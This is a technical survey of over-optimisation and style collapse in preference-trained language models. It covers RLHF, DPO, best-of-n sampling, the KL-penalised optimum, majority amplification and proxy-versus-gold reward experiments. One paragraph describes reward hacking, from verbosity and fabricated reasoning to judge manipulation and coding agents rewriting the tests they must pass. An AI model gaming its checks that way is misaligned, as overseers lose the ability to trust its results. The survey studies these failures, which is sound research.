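# Over-optimisation and style collapse in preference-trained language models

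## How preference training works and what over-optimisation means

Preference training tunes a language model on judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. It comes late in the development of a chat assistant and accounts for much of the tone, layout and length of the assistant's answers. Developers turned to it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. The judgements are an imperfect substitute for what users want, so if training pushes a model hard enough towards whatever did well in the comparisons, its score can keep rising after its answers stop improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It often comes with style collapse, in which a model's answers converge on a narrow range of wording, structure, length or content.

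### One prompt through the pipeline

A language model is first trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Given the question "Why are the leaves on my tomato plant turning yellow?", it may produce three more questions, as might appear on a gardening forum. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by continuing the same next-token training on prompts paired with good answers, until the model reliably replies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge answers.

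The fine-tuned model then produces two answers to the tomato question. One gives overwatering as the cause in two sentences, and the other lists five possible causes. A labeller picks the list. Ouyang and colleagues instead asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Their labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so a second person would have chosen differently on more than a quarter of pairs.

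A reward model turns these choices into a score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), a curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Fitting minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss does not depend on why the labeller picked the list, so if labellers tend to pick longer answers, a reward model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher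 scores. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested on labellers outside the training group predicted those labellers' choices 69.6% of the time. The reward model's score is called the proxy reward.

Reinforcement learning comes next, and the language model now goes by the name of policy: a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The whole procedure, reward model included, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its usual objective has two terms:

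maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The prompt is x, and y is an answer drawn from the policy π. The reference model π_ref is normally the supervised model that training started from. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own answers, measured in nats. If the reference model gives a certain answer 2% of the time and the policy gives it 20% of the time, its log ratio is 2.3 nats. The penalty on that answer is 0.23 points of reward when beta is 0.1, and about 0.05 when beta is 0.02. A smaller beta therefore means harder optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it also keeps answers varied and prevents collapse onto a few high-reward ones.

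Training recipes have grown longer since 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes added rounds of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and newer pipelines that train several specialist models and then distil them into one. Many of these longer recipes still include preference training. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million preference pairs, and the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training combined rewards for checkable answers with rewards from preference models.

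### Two other ways to apply the pressure

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the formula for the policy that would maximise the penalised objective exactly, and used it to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that needs only the pairs:

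−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

DPO's loss also depends only on how much the probability of the chosen answer grows relative to that of the rejected one. If training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the ratio between them grows fourfold. The ratio also grows fourfold, and the loss is identical, if the chosen answer falls to half its old probability and the rejected one to an eighth. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall in practice, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to answers outside the training pairs. Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

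Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's parameters. The system draws n answers, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, so a larger n applies more optimisation pressure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the resulting KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. They also found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so equal KL is a poor sign of equal optimisation pressure when the methods differ.

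### Where over-optimisation begins

Over-optimisation happens when further training raises the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Detecting it requires a second measure to stand in for true quality. This can be fresh human judgement or, because that is expensive, a gold reward, which is a score that experimenters treat as true quality and often take from a larger reward model.

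True quality can keep rising even when the proxy is imperfect. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. In this case, average quality never declines as proxy reward increases. If quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average half a point of true quality. A decline requires worse errors than this kind of noise. One likely source is training that leads the model to produce kinds of answer the labellers seldom compared, for which the reward model's scores are little better than guesses.

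Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may earn high proxy reward even on new prompts, and Lambert attributes the problem to the metric. A model can also overfit without being over-optimised. The supervised models behind InstructGPT overfitted after one pass through the data, as measured by loss on held-out examples, but Ouyang and colleagues trained them for 16 passes because more passes improved both the reward score and human ratings.

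Over-optimisation also differs from cheating on a task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, class both as reward hacking and arrange them by depth, from surface features such as verbosity, through fabricated reasoning and manipulation of the judge, to tampering with tests or tools. A coding agent that rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass interferes with the checking itself. A chat model that adds a fifth bullet point does not, because it is only using a format that labellers liked and training made more common. Wang and colleagues argue that shallow exploitation can escalate into the deeper sort. Even if they are right, the bullet points can be explained without assuming that the model has plans or intentions.

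### Three symptoms

An invented example shows the symptoms together. Before preference training, three samples for the tomato question might be:

> "It's probably overwatered. I'd let the top of the soil dry out first."
>
> "If it's only the lowest leaves, the plant may be short of nitrogen."
>
> "Are there any brown spots? Those would point to blight."

After too much of it, all three samples might begin and end like this, with three headed paragraphs on water, nutrients and disease in between:

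> "Great question! Yellow leaves are definitely a sign of overwatering, though many factors can play a role. […] Every plant is different, so consider consulting a local gardening expert."

The answers have become longer. They express confidence in the wrong places, using "definitely" for a guess and ending with a caution that would fit any question about any plant. They have also lost their variety, so a reader now learns nothing new from a second sample.

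Milder versions appear in real systems. Lambert shows two answers from Tülu 3 models to a question about RLHF. The answer from before preference training is four paragraphs of prose. The answer from after it covers similar ground at greater length, with numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges. Lambert lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!", repetitive hedging and excessive apology among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models. Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's remaining faults.

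None of these features is a defect in itself. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, acknowledge that a longer answer may be more informative. Caution is appropriate when a claim is doubtful, and a model should give the same answer each time it is asked the same sum. The features become symptoms when they become more common without any gain in quality, so each needs to be measured separately from the reward.

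### Measures of quality, confidence and variety

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a human or model judge prefers one model's answer to another's. If the judge prefers the new model on 52 prompts out of 100 and the old one on 36, with 12 ties that count as half, the new model's win rate is 58%. The figure means little unless the reader knows what the other model was. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

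Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has 90% confidence in 60 of its answers and gets 45 of them (75%) right, a gap of 15 points. It has 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 of them (60%) right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because it uses only the size of each gap. The confidence can come from the probabilities the model computes or from what it states in words, and these may differ. Hedging is only a matter of wording, so a model can hedge on a claim to which it assigns a high probability.

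There are several measures of variety, because answers can differ in wording, in meaning or in both. Distinct n-grams is the number of different runs of n words in a set of answers, divided by the total number of runs. "Water it less often" and "water it more often" contain six two-word runs, five of them different, for a score of 0.83. "Water it less often" and "cut back on watering" score 1.0, the maximum. The two paraphrases therefore score higher for variety than the two opposite pieces of advice. The score also tends to fall as texts get longer, because long texts repeat common phrases, which makes it hard to compare a model that writes short answers with one that writes long ones.

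Mean pairwise embedding distance comes closer to measuring differences in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. If three answers lie at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 from one another, the mean is 0.4. The result depends on the quality of the embedding model, which may place "less often" and "more often" close together too.

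The Vendi score converts the similarities between answers into an effective number of different answers. For n answers, it is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities (1 for identical, 0 for unrelated) after every entry is divided by n. Four identical answers score 1 and four unrelated answers score 4. Unlike the average distance, the score distinguishes a sample of two answers that each appear twice from a sample of four partly different answers. Two identical pairs with nothing in common give two nonzero eigenvalues, both 0.5, and a score of 2. The average distance between those four answers is 0.67. Four answers that are all 0.67 apart have the same average distance but score 3.5.

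Any of these measures can describe how much repeated answers to one prompt differ (per-prompt variety) or how much answers to different prompts differ in style and content (across-prompt variety). A model might give ten different diagnoses of the tomato plant and still put every answer to every question under three bold headings.

Token entropy is the policy's uncertainty about its next token, −Σ p log p over the possible tokens. It is a different quantity again, though people often treat it as a measure of variety. A policy split evenly between "sofa" and "couch" has an entropy of 0.69 nats at that point, although the choice doesn't change the meaning. If a 200-token answer starts with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability and every later token is then certain, the average token entropy is about 0.003 nats, although half the answers contradict the other half.

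### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions, which real training may violate. A controlled experiment can identify a cause because the experimenters change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed. For example, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a simple function of length. Such experiments mostly use models far smaller than commercial ones. Researchers can also compare checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive points in training, to find the stage at which a property changes, though data and method often change at the same stage. Observing deployed models shows how they behave but seldom why, since developers publish little about their training. To find a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before quality falls, researchers have to track several quantities through the same training run and compare when each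 one changes.

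## What theory predicts about variety and confidence

The penalised objective has an exact solution, so a short calculation shows what preference training would produce if it fully reached its goal. At the penalty weights developers commonly use, the trained policy would almost always choose the response favoured in the comparisons, even when its advantage is slight. The same calculation gives a reason to expect overconfidence.

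### The policy that maximises the objective

For a single prompt, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the maximum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z, and put that expression into the objective. The terms containing π_ref cancel, leaving

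E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second contains a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. DPO has the same optimum because Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from this formula.

Z drops out of the ratio between two answers:

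π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The reward gap multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap. Beta enters only as a divisor of the gap, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing beta by ten. Two training runs with the same beta can therefore change the odds by very different amounts if their rewards are on different scales.

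### Small majorities become large ones

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to blame yellow tomato leaves on overwatering or on a lack of nitrogen, and 55% of raters prefer the first answer. Given enough comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model reproduces that share with a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With a beta of 1, the odds are exp(0.20), or 1.22 to 1, and the policy gives the first answer 55% of the time, matching the raters. With a beta of 0.1, the odds are exp(2.0), or about 7.4 to 1, and the share rises to 88%. With a beta of 0.05, it is 98%.

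Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version. If a share p of raters prefers one of two possible answers, the optimal policy gives that answer with probability proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β). They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so p is raised to a power between 10 and 100. The table applies their formula to three levels of agreement, assuming a reference model that gives both answers equally often.

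| Raters who prefer the first answer | Policy's share, beta 1 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.05 | Beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The rule extends to more than two answers if the raters' choices fit the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry to rankings. In that case, p is the share of raters who like an answer best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and three other options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the starting model gives all four options equal probability and beta is 0.1, the optimal policy would give the minimum-wage answer 99.996% of the time.

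Raters' slight preferences about style can also combine into a large effect. Suppose an answer involves ten independent choices, such as whether to use headings or open with a compliment, that 55% of raters prefer the same option for each, and that the rewards for these choices add together. A reference model that is evenly split on every choice picks all ten popular options in 0.1% of its answers. The optimal policy does so in 28% of its answers when beta is 0.1 and in 84% when beta is 0.05.

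Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which minority preferences are virtually disregarded. With no KL penalty, a majority of 51% is enough to cause it, because always giving the higher-scoring answer earns the highest average reward. They stress that a perfect reward model does not prevent this, since the policy can still favour the majority's answer far more than 51% of the time. Style collapse can thus occur without over-optimisation in the strict sense, because a reward that matches what people want leaves no gap between the proxy and true quality.

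A beta of 1 does not guarantee a faithful result either, because the reference model already favours some answers over others. If it gives the two tomato answers in the raters' ratio of 55 to 45, the formula multiplies that ratio by itself and the policy moves to 60:40. With a beta of 0.1, it moves to 90:10. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Explicit Preference Optimization* for a family of losses that includes DPO. Under mild assumptions, a policy that improves on prompts where the reference model is poor must get worse on prompts where the reference model already reflects human preferences exactly.

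Both Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, even though removing the penalty makes the collapse complete. Their objection is that a single weight, beta, controls two different terms. The penalty equals the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy's answers are improbable under the reference model, minus the policy's own entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many answers. Developers who lower beta to let the model move away from the reference therefore also weaken the incentive to spread probability over several answers. If entropy had a separate weight of 1, a policy that started from an even split would reproduce the raters' 55:45 split. Both groups then trained models with modified penalties of this kind.

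Whether amplification is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If 55% of raters recognise the correct diagnosis and 45% miss it, users are better off with a model that nearly always gives the majority's answer. Slocum and colleagues accept this and compare the effect to a majority vote, which removes random error. In one dataset they used, raters disagree on 37% of pairs, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. Amplification does harm where several answers are legitimate, as with political opinions, short stories or a choice between synonyms.

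### Raters' taste for the familiar

Majority amplification does not by itself explain why models settle on stock phrases in particular. When two answers earn exactly the same reward, the formula leaves the ratio between them where the reference model had it. Typicality bias breaks such ties. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from psychological findings that people tend to like text more, and believe it more readily, when it is familiar and easy to process. Leaving out a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, they write the reward as

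r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer and α is the strength of the bias towards text that is probable under the language model. Dividing by beta and taking the exponential turns the added term into π_ref(y)^(α/β), so the optimal policy becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

With an α of 0.5 and a beta of 0.1, the exponent on the reference probability is 6. If the reference model splits 60:40 between two equally good answers, the optimal policy raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, which is a split of about 92:8. The effect is stronger with more answers. If the reference model produces five equally good, unrelated jokes with probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the optimal policy produces the first one 97% of the time, and the Vendi score of a large sample falls from 4.4 to 1.2.

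Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating. Then they computed each answer's log-likelihood per token under two large base models (models without fine-tuning) and estimated how strongly it predicted the helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base (each ±0.07), with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴.

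This is good evidence that α is greater than zero, but much weaker evidence about how far it sharpens a policy. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the measurement used the average per token. If the bias acts on the average, its effect on the exponent is divided by the answer's length in tokens. For a joke of 20 tokens, with an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the exponent is then 1.29 instead of 6.7, and a 60:40 split becomes 63:37 instead of 94:6. Among equally correct answers, a clearly written one may also be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of the measured bias is a reasonable preference for clarity. Finally, the measurement used base models, whereas training normally starts from a fine-tuned reference model.

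### How much collapse the objective builds in

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the loss of variety is the correct solution to the objective as developers usually set it up. They use "mode collapse" to mean that a policy concentrates on one region of good answers and neglects others. They count a policy as varied only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. Their argument applies the ratio formula above to three cases.

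When two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a small difference in reward is decisive. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a beta of 0.001, reportedly a common value, the higher-reward answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same gap means that it would be preferred in only 52.5% of comparisons.

When two answers earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays at the reference model's value whatever beta is. This is typical of training on mathematics, where every correct solution scores 1. A correct method that the reference model seldom uses therefore stays rare relative to one it uses often.

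When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, beta determines which answer the policy favours. In one simulation, the better answer had a reward of 1.0 and its rival 0.75, but the rival was 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. The formula predicts that the two answers are equally likely at a beta of about 0.13, and the policy switched to the better answer between 0.15 and 0.10. Lowering beta can therefore make a policy more varied at first, as a good but rare answer becomes about as likely as its rival, and then less varied as that answer becomes much more likely.

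However, the word "designed" goes too far. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every answer that is possible under the reference model remains possible under the optimal policy. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that putting all the probability on one of several equally rewarded answers is optimal without the KL penalty but not with it, though a small beta can still produce something close. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to protect against mode collapse. How much variety survives depends on the size of the reward gaps relative to beta. A less rewarded answer can keep a probability of 12%, or one as small as 10⁻⁴³, which is zero for practical purposes.

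Some concentration is also desirable. In training on checkable answers, *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026) distinguishes moderate sharpening, which makes a model more reliable, from over-sharpening, which discards valid alternatives. The equal-rewards case of GX-Chen and colleagues is hard to classify this way. A policy that keeps the reference model's uneven split between two correct methods fails their test for variety, even though training has removed only wrong answers. Developers who want both methods used equally have reason to change the objective, but the case does not explain why a model would become less varied than it was before training.

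The argument also conflicts with a common explanation for collapse, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* adopts. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the penalty uses the direction called reverse KL. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking because a simple distribution fitted with it tends to cover one peak of a complicated target and miss the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this holds for distributions too simple to match their target. A language model is flexible enough to approximate a target with several peaks, so collapse depends on whether the reward, the reference model and beta define such a target. They find that a penalty in the other direction can also have a concentrated optimum.

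### A rival explanation from the course of training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the maximisation of average reward itself. Average reward is the sum of each answer's probability times its reward, so an answer's influence on the next update grows with how often the policy already gives it. To isolate this effect, they give every possible answer its own adjustable score, turn the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them, and follow the gradient of average reward in continuous time. For any two answers i and j, the result is

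d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where a_i, the advantage, is the reward of answer i minus the policy's current average reward.

Suppose the policy gives two equally good answers to the tomato question 50% and 30% of the time, and a useless one 20% of the time. The good answers earn a reward of 1 and the useless one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. The more common good answer's score rises at a rate of 0.10 and the other's at 0.06, so the gap between two equally good answers widens. The closed-form optimum, however, keeps two tied answers in the reference model's ratio at every value of beta.

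Sinha and colleagues state that their equation holds with or without a KL penalty, as long as the objective remains expected return, but their proof covers only the objective without a penalty. A penalty adds a term to the gradient that opposes any departure from the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers. The closed-form policy is then the only policy that keeps every answer possible and at which the scores stop changing. Their claim that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards also needs a qualification. If every possible answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy does not change. The ratio between two equally good answers drifts only when there is a worse answer for them to replace.

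The account is more convincing as a description of training before it reaches the optimum, or of cases where the penalty is tiny or absent. In one of their simulations, 35 routes across a grid led to one goal and 7 led to another with the same reward. They trained a policy using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares answers sampled as a group, and added a bonus for entropy. The policy went to the first goal nearly 100% of the time. If all 42 routes had been equally likely at the start, preserving their ratios would have sent it there about 83% of the time. Practical algorithms can therefore lose variety that the optimum would retain.

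### From sharper answers to overconfident ones

Sharpening raises the probability of the leading answer without making that answer more likely to be true. For example, suppose a reference model assigns 60% to one option on each of 100 two-option questions. If that option is correct on 60 of them, the model is perfectly calibrated. If training then raises the model's probabilities to the sixth power and renormalises them, as in the typicality example, the leading options stay the same and are still correct 60 times, but each now has a probability of 92%. The expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.32.

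Users who see one sampled answer per question would notice a slight improvement. The reference model often draws the less likely option, so its samples are correct 52% of the time, compared with 58% for the sharpened model. Further sharpening can raise accuracy only to 60%, while the probability of the leading option approaches 100%.

Slocum and colleagues also use raters' preferences to predict poor calibration. In their example, 80% of raters choose an answer, and answers with that much support are right 80% of the time. A model that initially gives both options equal probability and is trained with a beta of 0.1 would become 99.9999% confident in those answers. High confidence is appropriate when correct answers reliably earn higher rewards, because accuracy then rises along with probability, but the model becomes overconfident when the reward gaps reflect taste, familiarity or the raters'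 own guesses.

These predictions concern the probabilities that a model computes, but majority amplification also applies to how a model words its confidence, since that is partly a matter of style. If 55% of raters prefer "definitely a sign of overwatering" to "probably a sign of overwatering", and the reference model uses both equally, the optimal policy at a beta of 0.1 uses "definitely" 88% of the time, whether or not the diagnosis is right. If raters favoured cautious endings by a similar margin, disclaimers would become just as common. The theory is therefore compatible with more hedging, more overclaiming or both, and predicting which will occur requires data on what raters prefer.

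Uniform sharpening is reversible in principle. Raising the sampling temperature to 6 takes the sixth root of each probability before normalising, which turns a 92:8 split back into 60:40. This works when the answer is a single token. In longer answers, the adjustment applies to each token separately, and Slocum and colleagues found that the text quickly became incoherent at temperatures above 1.

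### Where trained models depart from the optimum

Real training stops short of the optimum, sometimes on purpose, so a deployed model trained with a beta of 0.05 will not necessarily turn a 55% majority into 98%. How close a run gets to the optimum depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how changing one answer affects others through shared parameters, none of which appears in the formula. Xiao and colleagues discuss early stopping as a remedy but conclude that it cannot entirely remove the bias, because the training target is itself biased.

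The formula also assumes that the reward reflects the true share of raters on each side. Many datasets contain only one judgement per pair, which looks the same as unanimous agreement. DPO's loss on such a pair keeps falling as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so the ratio of their probabilities stops growing only when training ends or other pairs counteract it. A model can therefore favour the chosen answers in its training pairs more strongly than the raters' true preferences imply.

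With limited data, supervised fine-tuning may leave a model either less or more varied than the distribution it is meant to learn. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* by comparing how often two samples for the same prompt coincide under the model and under that distribution. Either outcome is possible because one component of the error can be positive or negative. Preference training has this error as well as the concentration caused by its objective, which remains however much data there is.

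Finally, the closed form applies to one prompt at a time and describes only an endpoint. It cannot by itself predict variety across prompts, which depends on whether the same features earn reward on every prompt and on how much training on some prompts changes the answers to others. It also does not predict the order in which variety, calibration and quality change during training.

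## Experiments that compare proxy reward with true quality

Researchers usually measure over-optimisation with a gold reward instead of fresh human judgements. Most of these measurements use a version of the design that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, so they share its weaknesses.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" model, treating its scores as true quality. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model wrote pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Of the 100,000 comparisons this produced, the team kept a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, with PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked its gold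 score. They scaled the gold score so that the starting policy averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation.

One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a muddled sentence about a tornado highest. The top sample's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. At 30,000 samples, the gold score rose again to 0.55. Single prompts behave erratically, so the published curves average over many prompts.

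### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the average gold score R. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. Both are coefficients fitted to data, and this β is unrelated to the KL weight, which is also called beta.

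If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = α/β = 5.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

In this example, 16 samples achieve four-fifths of the maximum gain, and nobody will ever draw enough samples to lose all of it. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.4, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that the gain peaks at 1.79 at a KL divergence of about 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148 nats. The formula cannot be right very close to zero divergence, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

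Gao and colleagues devised the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results of tests on up to 60,000. They attributed β mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, and said that random error in the proxy only lowers α.

### What changed the curves in 2022

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores that declined more slowly, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across sizes, while β shrank as the proxy grew. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results substantially, but training on the same data four times did not.

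Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected, though they compared only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Developers had added a KL penalty partly to prevent over-optimisation. Most surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. It only made the policy stop changing sooner, much as ending the run early would. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings, and left the penalty out of their other experiments.

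### The same hump in DPO

Training without a separate reward model produces the same rise and fall in quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven KL weights for each method. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

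For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with small KL weights usually peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model deteriorated less and, when trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the curves, but win rates still rose and then fell.

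The 2022 reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The hump therefore also occurs with DPO, but these data cannot distinguish between the two formulas.

The cause also differs from that in ordinary RLHF. DPO's loss does not constrain the probability of answers outside the training pairs. Suppose raters split evenly between two answers that the reference model treats alike. A policy that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each 1% and spends the other 98% on an answer nobody has rated. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether training drifts this way by teaching a small network a single preference between two short sequences. Under all three methods, both sequences became less likely and some unrated ones gained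 substantial probability. This supports the suspicion that the probability DPO takes from rated answers goes to unrated ones, though only in a toy problem.

### Combining several reward models

Several proxies with different mistakes should be harder for a policy to exploit than a single proxy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the 2022 design with open models and randomly flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to make it more realistic. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores.

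Suppose all five proxies give one answer a score of 1.0, while four give a second answer 0.5 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 4.0. If the reward is the mean score, the second answer wins 1.2 to 1.0. It loses 0.5 to 1.0 if the reward is the lowest of the five scores, and 0.22 to 1.0 if the reward is the mean minus half the variance. The two cautious rules thus prevent one faulty proxy from deciding the outcome.

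In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule caused over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single proxy. In PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL weight of 0.01. A single proxy needed a KL weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, which lowered quality considerably.

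Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that they worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking survived because every member made the same errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically why this happens. As an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that is best for the average reward. Averaging cancels independent errors, but the policy inherits any bias in the average.

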